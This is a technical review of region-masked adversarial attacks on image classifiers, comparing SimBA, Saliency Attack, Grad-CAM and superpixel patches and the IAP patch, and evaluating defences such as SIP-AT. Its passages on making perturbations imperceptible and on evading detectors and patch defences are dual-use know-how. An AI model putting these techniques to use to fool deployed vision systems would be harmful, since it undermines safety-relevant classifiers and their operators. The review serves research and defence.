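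Using a mask to restrict changes to the object can also shorten the search in a black-box attack. An adversary who can't compute gradients might try pixels at random, changing each by 1 in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose each change raises the loss by an average of 1.5 across the whole image and 3 within the object. Raising the loss by 60 then takes about 40 pixels if the search covers the whole image and 20 if it covers only the object. But changes to the object can raise the loss by at most 75 in total, so the masked attack fails if the label changes only after a rise of 90.

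### Random search on the object

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) works much like this. It picks a random value in the image, changes it by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence falls. In *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and Zhu (2022) restricted this search to the object. They located the object with YOLOv4, which draws boxes around objects, and HVPNet, which detects salient objects, and used the area where the two results overlapped. If the box was more than three times as large as the overlap, they used the whole box, because HVPNet had probably missed part of the object.

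They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on four CNNs. They then repeated the test on photographs from 298 ImageNet classes that match the objects YOLOv4 can detect. The table compares SimBA without the mask and with it:

| Photographs | Network | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | ResNet-50 | 1,538 → 1,465 | 4.21 → 4.04 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
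| All classes | ResNet-18 | 1,194 → 1,118 | 3.95 → 3.80 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| All classes | VGG-16 | 1,706 → 1,559 | 3.82 → 3.63 | 97.4 → 97.5 |
| All classes | Inception v3 | 3,785 → 3,573 | 6.52 → 6.39 | 94.9 → 94.7 |
| Matching classes | ResNet-50 | 1,462 → 1,216 | 4.17 → 3.82 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| Matching classes | ResNet-18 | 1,161 → 1,012 | 3.96 → 3.69 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| Matching classes | VGG-16 | 1,502 → 1,217 | 3.96 → 3.47 | 98.6 → 98.6 |
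| Matching classes | Inception v3 | 3,896 → 3,243 | 6.60 → 6.18 | 94.4 → 96.2 |

The mask reduced the number of queries by 5% to 9% on all classes and by 13% to 19% on the matching ones. The paper's headline figure of 24.16%, the largest reduction in the study, is the fall in median queries for VGG-16 on the matching classes. Zhou and colleagues chose the mask's settings by attacking ResNet-50 on the matching classes, which may have slightly favoured their method there.

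In the 100-pixel image, the mask would cut the search in half. The reduction here is smaller, which suggests that real objects are less sensitive relative to their backgrounds than in that example, or that the masks missed many of the most sensitive pixels. On Inception v3, the mask raised the success rate on the matching classes by almost two points. A mask can't strengthen the best possible attack, so the rate probably rose because SimBA stopped after 20,000 queries and the masked version made better use of them.

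A poorly placed mask can make an attack take more queries than using no mask. With HVPNet's region alone, the attack on ResNet-50 took 1,675 queries on all classes, compared with 1,538 without a mask. HVPNet selected the screen in a photograph labelled "keyboard" and included a bird's reflection in another. Using boxes alone on Inception v3 also raised the average, from 3,785 to 4,079 queries.

### Refining changes in a salient region

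*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a mask mainly to make black-box attacks less visible. The method tries raising or lowering blocks of 16 by 16 pixels by 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. It picks the block that harms the classifier most, divides it into smaller blocks and repeats the test on those. A salient object detection program supplies the mask, so the adversary doesn't need the classifier's gradients.

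They attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured visibility with a formula called most apparent distortion (MAD). They chose it because an earlier study had found it closest to people's own ratings, and they treated changes with a MAD of 30 or less as basically invisible. They also applied the mask to two existing methods, Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack, which normally change practically every pixel. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the results were:

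| Attack | Success rate (%) | Successful with MAD of 30 or less (%) | Pixels changed (%) | L2 norm | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 98.5 | 14.8 | 100 | 22.2 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious with mask | 96.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 13.5 | 45.4 |
| Square | 99.6 | 2.4 | 99.0 | 25.4 | 57.7 |
| Square with mask | 96.0 | 22.8 | 34.3 | 14.6 | 38.7 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4 | 85.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 12.6 |

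The mask alone lowered both methods' success rates by a few points but made Square Attack much less visible. It also lowered Parsimonious Attack's average MAD, but slightly fewer of that method's attacks were both successful and below the threshold.

Parsimonious Attack's L2 norm fell almost entirely because the area was smaller. The attack changes every value it may alter by the same amount, so its L2 norm grows with the square root of the area. A mask that leaves 35.5% of the pixels should cut the norm to √0.355, or 60%, of its previous size, and the actual figure was 61%.

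To see how much the salient region contributed to their own method, Dai and colleagues ran it on 1,000 photographs with different search areas:

| Search area | Success rate (%) | Successful with MAD of 30 or less (%) | Average queries | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6 | 86.2 | 1,958 | 3.8 |
| Whole image | 95.5 | 79.6 | 2,563 | 4.2 |
| Outside the salient region | 78.2 | 57.0 | 3,128 | 6.5 |

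Most of the improvement comes from the gradual refinement. Without a mask, refinement produced successful attacks below the visibility threshold on 79.6% of the photographs, far more than Square Attack did with a mask. Restricting the search to the salient region raised that rate by 6.6 points and used 24% fewer queries. The unmasked version had the higher overall success rate, as we would expect if both searches are reasonably thorough.

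The comparison also adds to the evidence from the one-pixel tests that the object is the more vulnerable region. Judging by the share of pixels that the masked Parsimonious Attack changed, the salient region covered about 35% of the image. The area outside it was nearly twice as large, but attacks there succeeded less often and needed more queries and more changed pixels. They still succeeded on 78.2% of the photographs. The salient region may also have differed from the labelled object, as in the photograph of the keyboard.

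### Grad-CAM regions in white-box attacks

An adversary with full access to the classifier can compute which region matters to its prediction. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, used Grad-CAM to find what they call the contributing feature region and made larger changes where the Grad-CAM values were higher. They compared this with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches the whole image for a small change that causes an error. The targets were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-19 on ImageNet. SSIM measures the similarity between two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

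| Dataset | Attack | Success rate (%) | Values changed | L2 norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 93.2 | 3,060 | 2.85 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 97.4 | 3,072 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM region | 99.9 | 2,333 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 97.7 | 168,919 | 14.92 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | C&W | 99.3 | 200,256 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM region | 99.8 | 98,431 | 1.33 | 0.99 |

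The comparison with PGD is weak evidence that the region matters, because PGD could change each value by up to 16 levels and isn't designed to use less. C&W is a better comparison, and on ImageNet its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm than the regional attack's, despite changing about twice as many values. On CIFAR-10, the region contained 2,333 of an image's 3,072 values, or 76%, so the attack was barely concentrated. Qian and colleagues also used a different loss function from PGD, so their attack's higher success rate could have come from the loss rather than the region.

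In a more useful test, Qian and colleagues varied the threshold for including a pixel in the region. Raising it reduced the number of changed pixels without affecting the success rate, so at these settings an adversary could leave the parts of the image with low Grad-CAM values unchanged. They did not try a region of the same size elsewhere in the image, so the test doesn't show that the choice of region mattered.

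They also blackened pixels in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Blackening everything outside the region lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, while blackening the region lowered it by at least 60. They describe the region as smaller than the rest of the image. But if it was as large as in the attack, it covered three-quarters of the image, so the first test left three-quarters of the image visible and the second left only a quarter.

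The regional attack, computed on one CNN, often fooled others. On ImageNet, 85.6% of the regional attacks computed on ResNet-50 also fooled ResNet-101, compared with 60.7% for PGD and 57.8% for C&W. Qian and colleagues suggest that different CNNs rely on similar regions of an object. But M-DI²-FGSM, a whole-image version of FGSM designed to work across models, reached 84.4%, so an adversary can get nearly all of this advantage without a mask.

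### Perturbing superpixels

Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, confined the perturbation to a salient region and applied the same change to every pixel in a superpixel, a small group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. This makes the perturbation look more like a slight recolouring than like grain. They report that changing the background was less useful than changing the salient object, and that the attack remained effective despite these tight limits. Its main advantage was that it withstood defences that process the image and was harder to detect with programs that look for hidden signals in images.

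Using the same change for a whole group makes the perturbation weaker. Under an L-infinity budget, a group of pixels contributes

ε · |sum of gᵢ| instead of ε · (sum of |gᵢ|)

For four pixels with gradients of 3, 3, −3 and 1, changing them all by the same ε gains the attacker 4ε, instead of the 10ε from choosing each pixel's sign separately, because the third gradient has the opposite sign to the others. Smaller superpixels reduce this gain less. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more superpixels make an attack more effective but also easier to disrupt.

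Superpixels can help an attacker even without deciding which region is the object. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) used them in place of the rectangles that black-box attacks usually change one at a time. Success rates rose by an average of 2.10% over existing attacks, mostly on classifiers that were already robust. The paper also introduced a new search method, so the superpixels may account for only part of the gain.

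### The cost of a small region

As the mask gets smaller, it leaves out more of the gradient, and eventually the attack fails. Reddy and Gujral measured this on Inception v3 with 50 ImageNet photographs, using square masks in the middle of the image. They limited FGSM to changes of 0.05 and PGD to 0.02. They counted PGD and C&W as successful if the label changed within 250 steps, and FGSM if the classifier's confidence fell by at least half.

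| Mask setting | Area implied by the FGSM results (%) | FGSM success (%) | PGD success (%) | C&W success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 82 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 72 | 100 | 88 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 60 | 84 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 22 | 36 | 72 |

The paper defines the setting as the share of pixels that the attack may change, but its results suggest that the setting is the share of the image's width and height that the mask spans. FGSM changes every value inside the mask by the same amount, so its average change over the whole image should be proportional to the mask's area. At the three smaller settings, the average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which fits masks that cover 56%, 25% and 6% of the image. If the masks were those sizes, PGD still succeeded on 84% of the photographs when it could change only a quarter of the image, and its success rate fell to 36% only when the mask covered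 about one-sixteenth.

The smallest mask also made the attacks much slower. PGD needed about 24 times as many steps as it did on the whole image, and C&W about seven times as many. The range between PGD's largest and smallest change almost quadrupled, which is hard to reconcile with the stated budget. PGD moved each value by 0.01 per step, so the range should already be 0.02 after one step. The limit of 0.02 in either direction caps the range at 0.04, so it should at most double. The masked attacks may therefore have had a larger budget than the unmasked ones.

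C&W's rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three photographs. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that results from one network may not apply to others. They did not fit the masks to the objects. A mask of the same size placed over the object might disadvantage the attacker less, particularly in photographs with an off-centre subject.

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, tested regional attacks on several ImageNet models. For some regions, these attacks needed significantly less L0, L2 and L-infinity distortion than whole-image attacks. L0 distortion falls because a mask limits the number of pixels that can change. The whole-image attacks must have used more L-infinity distortion than they needed, since an optimal whole-image attack can always match a regional attack within the same L-infinity limit.

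Regional attacks may be less reliable against a model the adversary can't access. Ozbulak and colleagues found that, on average, 76% of their adversarial images still worked across models when the perturbation was limited to a region, so an adversary who relies on a substitute model would expect some failures.

### What people notice

Researchers disagree about where changes are easiest to hide. Zhou and colleagues argue that small changes are less noticeable on objects, which usually have more edges and texture than backgrounds. A faint pattern is harder to see in fur than in a clear sky, for example. Tong and colleagues argue that an adversary can make larger changes in the background without arousing suspicion, because people look mainly at the foreground.

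Texture helps to hide a change that is nearly invisible. The viewer's attention matters more once the change is visible, because the viewer may still ignore it or take it for part of the scene.

Tong and colleagues tested their idea with a dual-perturbation attack, which has a separate budget for each region. With an L2 budget of 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background, the attack reduced accuracy to below 10% on a ResNet-34 that they had adversarially trained with a budget of 2 for the whole image. This doesn't show that the background was more vulnerable, because its budget was ten times larger. With the same budgets in the 100-pixel image, the object would add 2 × 15 = 30 to the loss and the background would add 20 × 8.7 = 173, about 85% of the total, even though each background pixel is only a third as sensitive as an object pixel.

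Tong and colleagues divided the images into foreground and background using DeepGaze II, a program that predicts where people will look. They used the same program to check whether the altered background had become conspicuous, and in most cases it still placed more than 90% of the predicted gaze in the foreground. Penalising the attack for drawing attention to the background barely weakened it. But they did not show the images to people, and someone checking a photograph for tampering may look at it differently from a casual viewer. The test set was also small, with ten photographs from each of ten classes.

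Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice perturbations. They showed each of 330 participants 50 pictures of birds, some unaltered and others with perturbations of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. Most noticed those of 4 levels, and more than 80% noticed those of 8. Concentrated attacks often need larger changes, which may make them easier to notice. In the 100-pixel image, moving an attack of 4 levels onto the object alone would require 8 levels to keep the same effect. The smaller area might offset the greater visibility of the larger change, but the study did not compare perturbations in different regions.

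Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, looked for places that matter to the classifier and also hide changes well. They gave each possible position of a square patch a priority:

priority = sum over the patch of (Grad-CAM value / visual sensitivity)

Visual sensitivity is high in smooth areas and low where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. Suppose a smooth part of a dog's nose has a Grad-CAM value of 0.9 and a visual sensitivity of 10, while the fur beside it has values of 0.5 and 2.5. Dividing the Grad-CAM value by the sensitivity gives a priority per pixel of 0.09 for the nose and 0.2 for the fur, so the patch goes on the fur even though the classifier relies more on the nose.

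The patch covered 14% of the image and was meant to make the classifier label the image "toaster". It succeeded in 99.5% of cases on ResNet-50, 99.1% on VGG-16 and at least 99.4% on two Swin vision transformers. The attack was also hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered photographs with the originals, with the option of answering that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of cases for the new attack and 94.5% for a masked version of PGD that could change each pixel value by 16 levels.

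Careful placement is only one possible reason for this difference. Dutta and Zhang also penalised visible changes while computing the patch, and they changed each pixel's three colour values together to keep its basic colour the same. When they varied each step separately, a stronger penalty made the patch harder to see but slightly less successful. Their way of changing the colours also hid the patch much better than Adam, a standard optimisation method, with little loss of success. The attack shows that a concentrated perturbation can be nearly invisible on both CNNs and transformers, although they note that it is less effective with smaller patches.

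Some newer attacks avoid visible noise by redrawing the object with a diffusion model. They locate the object using the model's attention maps, which link words in a caption to positions in the image. They then modify the caption to steer the last stages of generation towards details that cause misclassification. Pixel-based budgets are a poor measure of such edits, because a different but natural-looking coat on a dog may change thousands of pixels by large amounts without looking suspicious. This makes these attacks hard to compare with those that add a small perturbation.

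### Consequences for defenders

Concentrated attacks are harder for both people and programs to detect. Dai and colleagues trained a CNN to recognise attacked images. It flagged 85.4% of the images from Square Attack, 63.1% of those from Square Attack with a mask and 50.4% of those from Saliency Attack, a figure they interpret as random guessing. Feature Squeezing, a defence that checks whether simplifying an image changes its label, flagged 47.8%, 26.1% and 21.2% of the same three groups.

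Defences against patches often look for an area that attracts unusual attention from the classifier. Dutta and Zhang tested their nearly invisible patch against six patch defences, and it succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 0.3% to 54% for LaVAN, the conspicuous patch described earlier. In about 70% of the images with the nearly invisible patch, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch. A defender who searches only the brightest part of an attribution map would therefore miss most of these patches.

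Another idea is to remove or blur the background before classification. Tong and colleagues object that this depends on the program that separates the regions, which an adversary could attack too. They suggest training the classifier on dual-perturbation attacks instead, which requires a mask only during training. Their ResNet-34 was up to 40 points more accurate against dual-perturbation attacks than one trained with ordinary PGD. It was also moderately more robust to large PGD attacks on the whole image.

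Masks in adversarial training can also direct the perturbations towards or away from the important pixels. Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART), a 2024 method, allows only smaller perturbations to pixels that a class activation map marks as unimportant. In SIP-AT, Redgrave and Czajka instead leave the important pixels unchanged and perturb only the rest, so that the classifier can still learn from fine details of the object. They marked the important pixels with either human-drawn outlines or the gradients of another classifier.

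They tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that could change any pixel in the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images and on images perturbed by up to 2 or 8 levels. The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 species.

| Dataset and network | Training | Unaltered | 2 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD on the whole image | 74.4 | 62.1 | 28.4 |
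| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0 | 70.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIP-AT, gradient masks | 82.3 | 72.4 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PGD on the whole image | 83.9 | 76.0 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5 | 68.7 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT, gradient masks | 86.1 | 75.7 | 36.5 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | PGD on the whole image | 34.6 | 22.2 | 4.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | PART | 46.7 | 30.1 | 4.2 |
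| Birds, ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, human-drawn masks | 52.3 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, gradient masks | 57.2 | 31.7 | 1.6 |

SIP-AT gave higher accuracy on unaltered images than PGD training or PART in every comparison. It maintained or improved robustness only in some cases, despite Redgrave and Czajka's claim that it does so. On WideResNet-34, accuracy under the strongest perturbations was nine points lower than with ordinary PGD training. Gradient masks also did worse than PGD training on birds at 8 levels, while human-drawn masks did slightly better.

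A weaker training attack may explain much of this pattern. The gradient masks protect the smallest set of values that together hold at least half of the total gradient. In the 100-pixel image, these would be the 25 object pixels, and an L-infinity attack on the remaining pixels would have half its usual effect. Training against a weaker attack tends to raise accuracy on unaltered images and lower it under strong perturbations, regardless of which pixels are protected.

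Another result in the same study supports this explanation. Friendly adversarial training protects no region but uses perturbations just strong enough to cause an error. On the bird photographs, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 53.2% accuracy on unaltered images, 35.3% at 2 levels and 5.6% at 8 levels, slightly better than SIP-AT with human-drawn masks on all three. Redgrave and Czajka could test the importance of location more directly by protecting randomly chosen pixels that hold the same share of the gradient.
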